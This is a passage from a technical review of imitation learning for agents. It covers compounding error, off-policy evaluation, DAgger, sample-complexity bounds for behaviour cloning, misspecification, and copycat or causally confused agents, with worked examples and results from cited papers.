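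Spencer and colleagues also use the weights to train the agent. A policy that must make errors somewhere should make them in states it rarely visits, and weighted training encourages this. Training changes which states the policy visits, so the weights go out of date. Their method therefore runs each new policy in a simulator, recalculates the weights and trains again. It needs no further help from the expert, and its limit is Tu(ε_w + γ), where ε_w is the weighted error and γ accounts for errors in the estimated weights. To reduce the largest weights, they suggest raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns a weight of 10 into about 3.2, but it also moves the average back towards the uncorrected one.

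### Estimating an agent's reward from another agent's runs

*Off-policy evaluation* applies the same idea to rewards. It uses runs logged under one policy to estimate how much reward a different policy would earn. The logs must contain the rewards, but they need no expert labels. In the basic method, importance sampling, each logged run gets the weight

w = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the logged action / logging policy's probability of it)

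The estimate is the average of w times the run's total reward. It is correct on average if the logging policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

Multiplying the probability ratios from every step makes the weights vary widely in long runs. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions by a coin toss, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight is 1 at any horizon, but the average squared weight after T steps is 1.04ᵀ, which is about 1.5 for 10 steps, 50 for 100 and 2,550 for 200. In a typical 200-step run, with each action taken half the time, the weight is 0.017. The average stays at 1 only because a few rare runs have enormous weights, and a sample of 1,000 runs may contain hardly any of them. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave the problem its name and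 observes that the variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Two variations are meant to avoid the long product. One weights each reward using only the actions up to that point, since later actions can't have affected it. The other, marginal importance sampling, weights each reward by how much more often the new policy visits that state and takes that action than the old one. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that at a finite horizon both can have higher variance than the basic method, and worked out conditions under which they reduce it. Marginal weights help little when the state is the whole context, as it is for a language-model agent, because the frequency ratio of a context is itself a product over all earlier actions.

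No form of weighting helps with states missing from the logs. Two environments can be identical wherever the logging policy goes and differ only where it never goes. They produce the same logs, so no calculation on the logs can tell them apart, although the new policy might succeed in one and fail in the other. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) adds that collecting more logs under the same policy doesn't fill such gaps.

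They propose a limited number of *probes*, which are extra runs under a policy designed to reach the under-represented states. To choose that policy they minimise

Ψ = sum over all state–action pairs of (share under the new policy)² / (share in the logs and probes together)

Ψ is 1 when the data match the new policy and grows without limit as a state that policy visits disappears from the data. For the driving agent, counting only on-track and off-track states, Ψ is 2.65. If a tenth of the data came from probes that spent four fifths of their steps off track, Ψ would fall to 1.12. The probes have to reach the missing states from the usual starting point, and Li, Bi and Ding include this restriction in their calculation. In a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and a driving task based on Waymo's road data, their estimates were more accurate than those from logs alone or from other probe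 designs. The improvement still requires running probes in the environment.

### Logs from language-model agents

As expected, long runs have made off-policy evaluation difficult for language-model agents. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested several estimators on question answering, text-based science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. The logs always came from a different model than the one being evaluated. When half of the evaluated agent's actions were made random, the importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

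Liu, Xiong and colleagues then checked whether each estimator ranked a set of policies correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is correct, and −1 means it is reversed. Basic importance sampling averaged −0.61 over six comparisons, so it usually ranked the worse policies higher, even though it had the logging model's true probabilities, which are rarely available for a closed model. Dividing by the sum of the weights raised the average to 0.48, but they attribute the good scores partly to ties that arose when tiny weights rounded to zero. Fitted-Q evaluation, which learns to predict future reward from the logs, averaged 0.10.

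Liu, Xiong and colleagues' own method, which learns a simulator from the logs and lets the new agent act inside it, averaged 0.82. This is promising, but five of the six comparisons had only five policies each, all made from a single agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. An estimator could rank these policies correctly just by giving lower scores to those with more random actions. Telling two competent agents apart is harder, and a correct ranking doesn't show that the estimated rewards are close to the true ones, as they acknowledge.

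Other methods avoid the long product of weights by treating each step separately. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coaching system that chooses a tool and a conversational style at every turn. The evaluation uses pilot logs from 23 sessions and weights each turn separately, and at most 0.29% of the weights exceeded the cap of 50. But it can't show how a choice at one turn affects the user's later turns, and the paper doesn't claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. Developers make a similar compromise when they train a language model on text from an earlier version of the model. According to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), weights for whole sequences vary too much to be usable, so the standard practice is to correct each token separately. This corrects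 for differences in how the two versions choose the next token, but not for differences in the preceding text they would write. Both calculations stay stable because they ignore agent-caused shift.

Replaying logs without any weights is even worse. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports an experiment in which researchers switched to a different model partway through logged runs. When the new model continued on its own, 61–94% of the later actions changed. Only 3% of the states in the replay remained valid, and the replay was wrong about every outcome that mattered for success.

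### DAgger

The most direct way to find the own-state error is to let the agent act and ask the expert what to do in the states the agent reaches. Ross and colleagues based the training method DAgger (dataset aggregation) on this idea. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The agent performs the task with this policy, and the developer records the states it reaches.
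3. The expert names the right action for each of these states. This has no effect on the run, which continued with the agent's choice.
4. The developer adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Step 3 provides training data and, before the next policy is ready, an estimate of the current policy's own-state error. This estimate is the share of the expert's answers that differ from the agent's actions.

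The guarantee relies on the fact that each policy faces its new states before it can train on them. Let ε_N be the average error, over all the states collected in N rounds, of the best single policy that the developer could have chosen with hindsight. Under the right conditions, the average own-state error of the successive policies exceeds ε_N by an amount that shrinks towards zero as N grows. At least one of the policies is no worse than the average. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of them therefore satisfies

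J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

Ross and colleagues prove this for a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't generally have, and for unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in their proof grows with u²T². The value of ε_N can also be much higher than a cloned policy's held-out error, because the agent has to fit both the expert's normal behaviour and its recoveries. DAgger doesn't reduce u either, so in a task where the agent can't recover from a mistake, a mistake does as much harm as before.

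In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the steps so that a poor policy doesn't waste the whole run. The recorded states then no longer result from the agent's actions alone. If the expert takes each step with a probability of 1%, about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one expert step. An error measured on the recorded states may therefore be lower than the agent's error when it acts alone.

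In Ross and colleagues' experiments, a linear policy learned from a human driver to steer a kart in a racing game. Training the cloned policy on more human laps did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies learned to get free after they had got stuck and the expert had supplied the actions it would take there.

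The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, as in Kääriäinen's example. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. An earlier mistake changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same.

All of this takes a lot of labels. Each lap of the kart track produced about 1,000 states, so fifteen rounds took some 15,000 steering decisions. The Mario experiment used 5,000 states per round for 20 rounds, which was practical because the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. People find the work difficult, as Spencer and colleagues note, because they have to give quick steering commands that have no effect on what they see. (For language-model agents, a stronger model can supply the answers.)

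Experts can do less labelling if they label single states instead of whole runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proposes a version of DAgger in which the expert labels one randomly chosen state from each of the agent's runs. Earlier theoretical work found that no interactive method can beat cloning in the worst case when labelling is counted in whole runs. When it is counted in single states, the new version needs fewer labels than cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from. Labelling single states is also efficient for measurement, since a developer with one label from each of 1,000 runs can estimate an own-state error of 3.2% to within about one percentage point.

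### Predicting whether an agent will recover

u describes how well the *expert* could recover from the agent's mistakes. In deployment the agent usually has to recover by itself, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, try to predict when it can. Their agents learn from demonstrations and practice, without seeing any reward. During training they also learn a simulator of the environment and a classifier that scores how closely a state and action resemble the expert's. To predict whether an agent can recover from a given state, the method starts the simulator there and lets the current policy act for five steps. The prediction is the best score in the last three steps, compared with the policy's usual score.

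Chen and colleagues checked these predictions in PointMaze, a navigation task in which momentum can carry the agent into a wall. They ran the policy in the maze itself and used the agent's actual position to record whether it returned to the expert's path within 15 steps. They calculated how often a state from which the agent recovered had a higher predicted score than one from which it didn't (the AUROC). The predictions improved with longer simulated runs and came closer to those of a reference method that used true distances. In a related comparison, predicted and observed recovery were strongly correlated, and more so for agents trained with the new method than with its closest predecessor, CMIL.

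This is good evidence that the score can rank states by how recoverable they are, at least in one maze. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show that a state with a score of 0.8 leads to recovery 80% of the time. Returning to the expert's path within 15 steps is also not the same as finishing the task.

The method uses the score to decide where the agent should practise. A separate exploring policy takes 150 of the 500 steps in each full training run and seeks out states that the simulator predicts poorly but from which the main policy could probably return. In PointMaze, average success over three training runs was 100%, compared with 41% for CMIL. Results on other tasks were mixed. In a handle-pressing task, for example, success fell from 75% to 70% under normal conditions but rose from 67.5% to 77.5% when the researchers added noise to the actions.

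Coverage also limits the simulator's predictions, because the simulator is itself a model trained on a particular set of states. Chen and colleagues prove that its average error during recovery is at most its average error in normal use multiplied by a coverage ratio, which here is the largest factor by which any state–action pair is more frequent during recovery. If recovery involves pairs that never occur in normal use, no finite multiple of the normal error is guaranteed to bound the error during recovery. Chen and colleagues list more reliable predictions in states far from the training data as a goal for future work. An agent that has made several mistakes in a row is likely to be in such a state.

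## Whether the agent can represent the expert it was trained on

An agent may have a held-out error of 0.5% because it was trained on too few recordings, in which case more recordings will lower the error. It may also have that error because no setting of its parameters reproduces the expert. For example, a car that steers by camera can't fully copy a driver who also listens for sirens. The policy class, Π, is the set of policies the network can express given its architecture and inputs. A problem is *realizable* if Π contains the expert's policy and *misspecified* if it doesn't.

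### When more recordings remove the error

A short argument shows why data is enough in the realizable case. Suppose the expert is deterministic, Π is a finite list, and the developer picks any policy on it that agrees with the expert at every recorded step. At least one policy always qualifies, because the expert's own is on the list. Now take a policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in more than a share p of the expert's runs. It survives n independent recorded runs with a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below e^(−pn). By the union bound, the chance that any such policy survives is at most |Π|e^(−pn). With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy therefore satisfies

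share of runs with any disagreement ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n

The held-out error ε can't exceed this share, so it also goes to zero as n grows. For a list of a million policies and 95% confidence, about 1,700 recorded runs bring the limit down to 1%, and ten times as many bring it down to 0.1%.

Spencer and colleagues found that the usual benchmarks for imitation learning fall into this easy regime. They used reinforcement learning to train an expert for each of seven control tasks, cloned it from 25 recorded runs, and averaged the results over seven random seeds.

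| Task | Expert's reward | Cloned agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 |
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 ± 164 | 4,605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 |

The cloned agent's average lies within the expert's margin on five of the seven tasks. On Hopper and Walker2d, which simulate a one-legged and a two-legged walker, it falls slightly below the margin, although the agent's and expert's ranges overlap. On the four-legged Ant, the agent's average is 20% below the expert's and falls within the margin only because the margin is so wide.

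Spencer and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are too easy to reveal compounding error. If ε is close to zero, T²ε can be small even for a long task. Some earlier papers reported poor results for cloning on tasks like these, but cloning did reasonably well when Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiments with better optimization and other network architectures. They recommend using benchmarks in which the expert and the agent have different policy classes, and reporting own-state error as a standard measure. Hiding some of the agent's inputs is one way to create this difference, though they warn that it can easily make a task unsolvable even for DAgger.

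### Counting runs instead of steps

The argument above limits the share of *runs* that contain an error, which is more informative than the share of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, base their analysis of cloning on this quantity. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent and the expert disagree at least once, and let R be the most reward that a run can earn. R is T if each step earns up to 1, and 1 if a checker only marks the finished run as a success or failure. The agent can lose reward only in runs with a disagreement, and at most R in each, so

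J(expert) − J(agent) ≤ Rp

(J here stands for total reward instead of total cost.)

The probability p is the same on the expert's runs as on the agent's own, unlike the error per step. A run in which the two agree throughout is equally likely whichever of them is acting, so the runs with any disagreement must also have the same total probability. For the car that stopped for a shadow, one route in ten contained an error, both in the recordings and on the road.

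When developers report a step-scored test, it matters how the wrong steps are distributed across runs. Suppose an agent takes 500 wrong steps in 1,000 held-out runs of 100 steps each. Its held-out error is 0.5% however those steps are distributed. If they fall in 500 different runs, the share of runs with at least one wrong step, p, is 50%, and the agent could lose up to 50 steps per run on average. If they fill five runs completely, p is 0.5%, and the limit is half a step. On a pass-or-fail task, the agent's failure rate could exceed the expert's by up to 50 percentage points in the first case and half a point in the second.

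Reporting p takes no extra labels. Its margin of error is also easier to calculate than that of a per-step error rate, because runs are independent of each other but steps within a run are not. If 5 of 1,000 runs contain errors, the 95% interval for p is about 0.2% to 1.2%. Counting the steps after each run's first error, as described earlier, can lower the limit further.

The older limit remains correct when the developer knows only the agent's error per step. Foster and colleagues stress that it is tight, and the junction task reaches it. Their improvement concerns how many recordings an agent needs. The usual calculation first limits ε to about ln|Π|/n and then multiplies it by RT. Either part of this calculation can be exact, but not both for the same agent. If every bad run contains a single error, ε is only p/T, and multiplying by RT gives Rp. If every step of a bad run is wrong, ε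 is p, and multiplying by RT overstates the possible loss by a factor of T.

### How much data the log loss needs

A neural network usually assigns a probability to each action, and the developer trains it by minimizing the log loss, the sum of −ln(probability of the expert's action) over all recorded steps. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic expert in Π, the resulting agent satisfies

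J(expert) − J(agent) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The horizon appears only through R. For a million policies and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 140R/n, so 1,400 recorded runs limit the loss to 10% of R whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. Real networks have infinitely many possible settings, and a measure of their complexity then takes the place of ln|Π|. The exact figure is of little use for a large network, but the formula shows how the need for data changes with the horizon.

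The proof compares the probabilities of whole runs. The squared Hellinger distance, D², is the sum over all possible runs of (√P_agent − √P_expert)². It is 0 if the agent and the expert produce every run with equal probability and 2 if they have no runs in common. The probabilities of the environment's responses are the same for every policy, so minimizing the log loss selects the policy that makes the recorded runs most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit D² to at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues show that p is at most 4D² when the expert is deterministic, and the agent loses at most Rp.

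How the loss grows with T also depends on whether the agent uses the same parameters at every step or learns a separate rule for each. The table omits constants, and Π₁ is the class of rules available at a single step.

| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate rule for every step |
|---|---|---|
| At most R per run | R ln\|Π\|/n | TR ln\|Π₁\|/n |
| Up to 1 per step (R = T) | T ln\|Π\|/n | T² ln\|Π₁\|/n |

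For agents that share parameters across steps, as nearly all neural agents do, including transformers, the error bound for cloning grows only in proportion to T, even when every step earns a reward. Earlier work had shown this only for methods that query the expert. Foster and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions about Π, no method can improve on order T/n in the worst case. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies, with u = 1, and the result holds even if the learner can query the expert in the states it reaches itself. Any advantage DAgger has in a realizable problem must therefore come from another property of the task or the policy class.

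To test the theory, Foster and colleagues gave each agent the same architecture as its expert but new random weights, which guaranteed that the agent could represent the expert. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed the same. On Walker2d, agents trained on the same number of recorded runs lost about the same share of reward at every horizon. On BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the share fell slightly as runs got longer. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer runs contain more examples.

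In two other tasks, longer horizons made the agent worse. The effect was mild in a simple driving game, where a collision ends the attempt, and clearer in a language task, where a small transformer had to close three kinds of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's rule, which becomes more complicated as the sequences get longer and so requires a larger policy class. They show that the expert network's weights grew with the horizon, much more for the brackets than for the car. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence is indirect, because weight size is only a rough guide to how much data a network needs.

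They also checked whether a loss on held-out recordings could rank different versions of an agent. During one training run on Walker2d, with 500 recordings of 500 steps each, the log loss closely tracked the reward that the agent earned when acting by itself. When they trained with squared error instead, several versions had nearly the same held-out error but earned quite different rewards. This is encouraging for the log loss, but the evidence comes from versions of a single agent on one realizable task. Ranking agents with different architectures may be harder.

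Developers should also check whether a reported log loss is an average per step or a total per run. Foster and colleagues show that if training stops slightly short of the best log loss, the limit rises by about R times the remaining excess *per run*. An excess of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over a run of 100 steps. If an agent samples its actions and copies a deterministic expert, an average log loss of L per run means that at most 1 − e^(−L) of its runs contain a disagreement with the expert, or 9.5% for L = 0.1.

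### Experts who make random choices

The share of runs with a disagreement is not a useful measure if the expert chooses at random. Even a perfect copy of Syed and Schapire's coin-tossing expert would match a recorded ten-step run only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a step-scored test would count an error in 99.9% of runs. This is a practical problem for language-model agents, because the model serving as the expert usually samples its output.

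The Hellinger distance still works here, since it compares how often runs occur and doesn't ask the agent to reproduce a particular one. For an expert with random choices, Foster and colleagues limit the loss to a constant times

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln n × ln(|Π|/δ)/n

where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. At each step, take the difference between the expected reward after the chosen action and the average over the actions the expert might have chosen. Squaring these differences and adding up their averages over the run gives σ². It is zero for the coin-tossing expert because both actions are equally good, and the first term disappears.

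If the choices matter, the first term shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recorded runs. With a reward at every step, σ can be as large as T, and an agent may then need on the order of T² runs to learn anything useful. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even if the agent can query the expert. If no single choice changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount, a number of runs proportional to T is enough.

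### When every step needs its own rule

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied tabular problems, in which the agent stores a separate action for every state and can't generalize between states. They proved that with |S| states and n recorded runs, any method loses at least on the order of |S|T²/n in the worst case (up to a maximum of T). Cloning a deterministic expert achieves this rate, so no other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

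The results are compatible because Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert's action in a state to depend on the step number. Knowing what the expert does in a state at step 20 then doesn't help the agent predict what the expert does in that state at step 21. An agent for a 100-step task must therefore learn 100 separate mappings from states to actions, which puts it in the bottom right cell of the earlier table.

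In the worst-case task, taking the expert's action earns a reward and leads to a new state drawn at random. After any other action, the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. Most draws give the same common state, but the others are rare, each with a probability of about 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Suppose there are 100 rare states and 10,000 recorded runs of 100 steps. At any given step, about 1% of runs are in a rare state, and in about 37% of those cases no recording contains that state at that step, so the agent has to guess. Over 100 steps, this happens at least once in about 31% of runs. If the agent could assume that the expert takes the same action in a state at every step, it could use all one million recorded steps, which would include each rare state about 100 times.

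Querying the expert doesn't help in this task. Once the agent departs from the expert's action, it is in the dead end, where the expert's answers reveal nothing about the other states. The agent learns most by following the expert throughout, which produces the same data as an ordinary recording. Where recovery is possible, querying helps an agent with separate rules for each step. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order uT ln|Π₁|/n, up to a logarithmic factor, for a version of DAgger. In the dead-end task, u is close to T, so the advantage disappears.

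Knowing how the environment responds to each action can help too. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a method that uses this knowledge. It copies the expert in every state seen in one half of the recordings. For the remaining states, it uses the other half to match how often the expert visits them and which actions it takes there. The loss then grows with T^1.5 instead of T². It can also be made to grow only with T, but then it falls more slowly as recordings are added.

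### When no available policy matches the expert

Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that every recorded run in Ross and Bagnell's junction task passes through the junction, so a cloned agent can learn which way to turn from a single recording and lose nothing. An agent that still takes the wrong road in half of its runs must have failed to fit an action that every recording contains. Either its policy class has no suitable rule (misspecification) or the training didn't find one, so more recordings may not remove this loss of order T²ε.

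For an agent trained to minimize its error per step, Foster and colleagues give a limit of order RT(ln|Π|/n + ε₀), where ε₀ is the share of recorded states on which even the best policy in Π disagrees with the expert. They note that this limit is tight in general. Collecting more recordings shrinks only the first term. A developer can look for ε₀ by training on 1,000, 2,000 and then 4,000 runs. If the held-out error roughly halves each time, the agent can probably represent the expert. If the error levels off, that suggests it can't, although poor optimization could also be the cause.

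Misspecification is common for language-model agents, because developers often train a small model on the runs of a much larger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how much worse such an agent can be than the best policy in its class. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(agent, expert) ≤ C × D²(best policy in Π, expert) + an error that shrinks with more data

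where D² is again the squared Hellinger distance between whole runs. C is the *approximation factor*. A factor of 1 would mean that with enough data the agent is as close to the expert as its class allows.

An invented example shows how ordinary training can fall short of this. Suppose Π contains only two policies and a run has 100 steps. Policy A copies a deterministic expert perfectly on 99% of tasks, but on the remaining 1% it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 10%. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 98% at every step of every task. The average log loss per run is 2.30 for A and 2.02 for B, so training selects B however many recordings there are. If the agents sample their actions, A departs from the expert in 1% of its runs and B in 87%. B is about 64 times as far from the expert as A in squared Hellinger distance.

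The log loss favours B because it penalizes A heavily at each of the 100 steps of a failed run, even though a run can fail only once. (B would make no errors if it always took its most likely action, but that isn't an option when the expert's own choices vary.) If Π had contained the expert, the expert's log loss of zero would have been lower than both. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor for the log loss can grow in proportion to T.

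They then compare what other methods can guarantee. The table below omits constants. In it, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and W is the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to the probability any policy in Π gives that action. For policy A, this ratio is 10.

| Method | Approximation factor C | Requirement or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | T ln W/δ | W must be finite |
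| Log loss on separate parts of the data, then a choice among the results | T ln W | W must be finite |
| Log loss with the expert's probabilities mixed in | T ln(Tn)/δ | Needs the expert's probabilities |
| Comparison of whole runs (ρ-estimator) | Constant | Impractical for large policy classes |
| Comparison of blocks of K steps | T/K | Two possible tokens; time and data grow quickly with K |

The ρ-estimator shows that the recordings contain enough information to avoid the factor of T. It compares policies in pairs by how likely each makes a recorded run, using a bounded score so that no run counts for more than 1. In the example, it would choose A, which does better on 99% of runs. However, it has to search for the policy whose strongest competitor beats it by the least, which is impractical for a large network. The search is quick with only a few candidates, so the method in the second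 row trains several policies with the log loss and uses the ρ-estimator only to choose among them.

C multiplies a squared distance, so its effect on performance is roughly its square root. Suppose the best policy in Π has a distance D of 0.01 from the expert. Ignoring constants, a factor of 1 guarantees a success rate within about one percentage point of the expert's. A factor of 100, for a run of 100 steps, guarantees a success rate only within about ten points. At 10,000 steps, the bound is about 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

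Rohatgi and colleagues then prove that methods that fit one step at a time cannot avoid a factor of order T, even with unlimited data. The proof covers any method that chooses its rule for a step knowing only the expert's rules up to that step and its own earlier rules, including some methods that query the expert. The factor makes no practical difference in the example used for the proof, because the best policy there has a squared distance of only 2^(−T) from the expert. For 100 steps that is less than 10⁻³⁰, which is still negligible when multiplied by 100. The result for the log loss itself doesn't have this weakness, since it also holds for larger distances.

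A different kind of method might avoid the barrier, but it would have to run in a reasonable time. Rohatgi and colleagues examine this for a simplified language model that computes each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of exp((ln m)^(1−c)) for any fixed c above 0, where m is the larger of the horizon and the number of features. This factor grows more slowly than any power of m. The result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that no fast algorithm can learn certain simple rules from noisy examples. A factor of √T is still possible, and for two possible tokens the block method reaches T/K in polynomial time for any fixed K. The hardness result doesn't apply if the developer has the expert's probabilities, as when a small model learns from a larger one whose weights are available.

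An agent can sometimes do well without representing the expert accurately. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated random rule, but correcting a wrong first move is simple. An agent that learns only from recordings needs many of them to copy the first move. An agent trained with DAgger learns the correction after a few runs and then matches the expert's reward. Its error on the recorded first moves could still be high, which would lower its score on a test that grades each step.

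## Agents that read their own past actions

A policy can have a low held-out error because it relies on a cue that works only while the expert is acting. The most common such cue is the previous action. The car that braked once by mistake kept braking because it relied on this cue.

### A better score for a worse driver

Suppose each recorded run has 100 steps and starts at a red light. The human brakes for 40 steps, the light turns green, and the human accelerates for the other 60. Agent A repeats the previous action. On the recordings it errs only at step 41, so its held-out error is 1%. Agent B ignores the previous action and looks at the light, which it misreads in 3% of frames. When the agents drive by themselves, A never releases the brake and is wrong on 60 of the 100 steps. B is still wrong on about three, so held-out error ranks the two agents in the wrong order.

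Training also favours A. Copying already gets 99% of the recorded steps right, so learning to read the light can lower the training error by at most one percentage point.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the agent can infer the past actions from its inputs. Two successive camera frames often reveal those actions, even if the developer doesn't supply them directly.

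### Evidence from games, simulated robots and cars

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, tested whether seeing the previous action makes an agent worse. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations of MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games. One network in each pair could also see the previous action, either as an extra input number or as a symbol on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of that number, or the ordinary screen.

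All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out data. Agents that weren't given their previous action as input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Agents that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned a lower reward.

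de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game GTA V. Both agents saw the road from above, and one also saw the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

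The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled pairs, but all three driving measures give the opposite ranking from the held-out score.

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether agents copied their past actions in six simulated robot tasks. The agents saw two successive observations, each showing only part of the robot's state. The researchers trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the network predicted the cloned agents' actions more accurately than the experts'. Its squared error for the clone was about a third of its error for the expert on HalfCheetah and about a fortieth on Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah agents never started moving, and a Walker2d agent fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it.

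Across the six tasks, the agents whose actions had become the most predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. Six tasks is a small sample, and failure could partly cause the predictability, since a robot that has already fallen may repeat its actions whatever made it fall.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem" in an agent that saw one camera image and its own speed. In the training recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next step, so the agent learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. A run counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, and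 most of the best results came from training on 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100.

The network was also trained to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the speed reading. With this training, success in a new town with new weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart after stopping.

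### A causal error or covariate shift?

de Haan and colleagues explain these failures with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well although the light is an effect of braking. They call this *causal misidentification*. In their account, the previous state and action act as a confounder, a common cause that makes the light and the next action go together. A policy that is to work in new states has to predict what the expert would do if someone *set* the light on or off, written p(action | do(state)). They prove that, under mild assumptions, this requires knowing which inputs actually cause the expert's actions.

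Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the supposed confounder in these experiments is fully observed, so p(action | do(state)) equals the ordinary p(action | state). With unlimited data that covers every relevant state, behaviour cloning would learn the right policy. They attribute the failures to finite data or to misspecification, discussed in the previous section. The agent makes few errors, but these feed back into its inputs, and the resulting covariate shift produces more errors.

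The traffic-light example fits their view. Every run contains one step when the light is green and the brake is still on, and the human accelerates. Given enough such steps, a network that can represent the human's rule will learn it. Codevilla and colleagues' result is harder to explain by a shortage of data alone, because a hundred hours of driving should also contain more restarts than ten hours. They attribute it to the variety of situations growing too slowly compared with the most common behaviour.

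The causal reading is right when the confounder is hidden, as Spencer and colleagues grant. In the earlier siren example, a car with only a camera copies a driver who also listens for sirens. When the driver in the recordings is braking on a road that looks open, he has usually heard a siren and should keep braking. If the car brakes there by mistake, its input is the same, but there is no siren and it should accelerate. Adding more recordings or reweighting them can't fix this, because the same input calls for a different action in the recordings than it does after the car's mistake. A hidden confounder could also have contributed to the inertia problem, since Codevilla and colleagues' expert was a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian.

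The two views lead to different tests. If the cause is covariate shift, the developer needs to know *where* the agent errs. The own-state error shows this best, but the developer can also run a quick check on the existing recordings by separately scoring the steps where the expert's action changes. Agent A's error is 1% overall and 100% on those steps.

If the cause is a misleading input, the developer can change only that input, for example by editing the brake light out of recorded images. If the agent then no longer brakes for a pedestrian, it was relying on the light. The developer has to guess which input to edit. If the confounder is hidden, the developer has to run the agent or question the expert. As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train policies that use different subsets of the inputs, then choose among them by running them or querying the expert. Spencer and colleagues object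 that expert queries are often impractical, though they accept that this method may need far fewer queries than DAgger.

### Errors in a language model's context

A language-model agent always reads its past actions, because they are part of its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured the effect of errors in those actions. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

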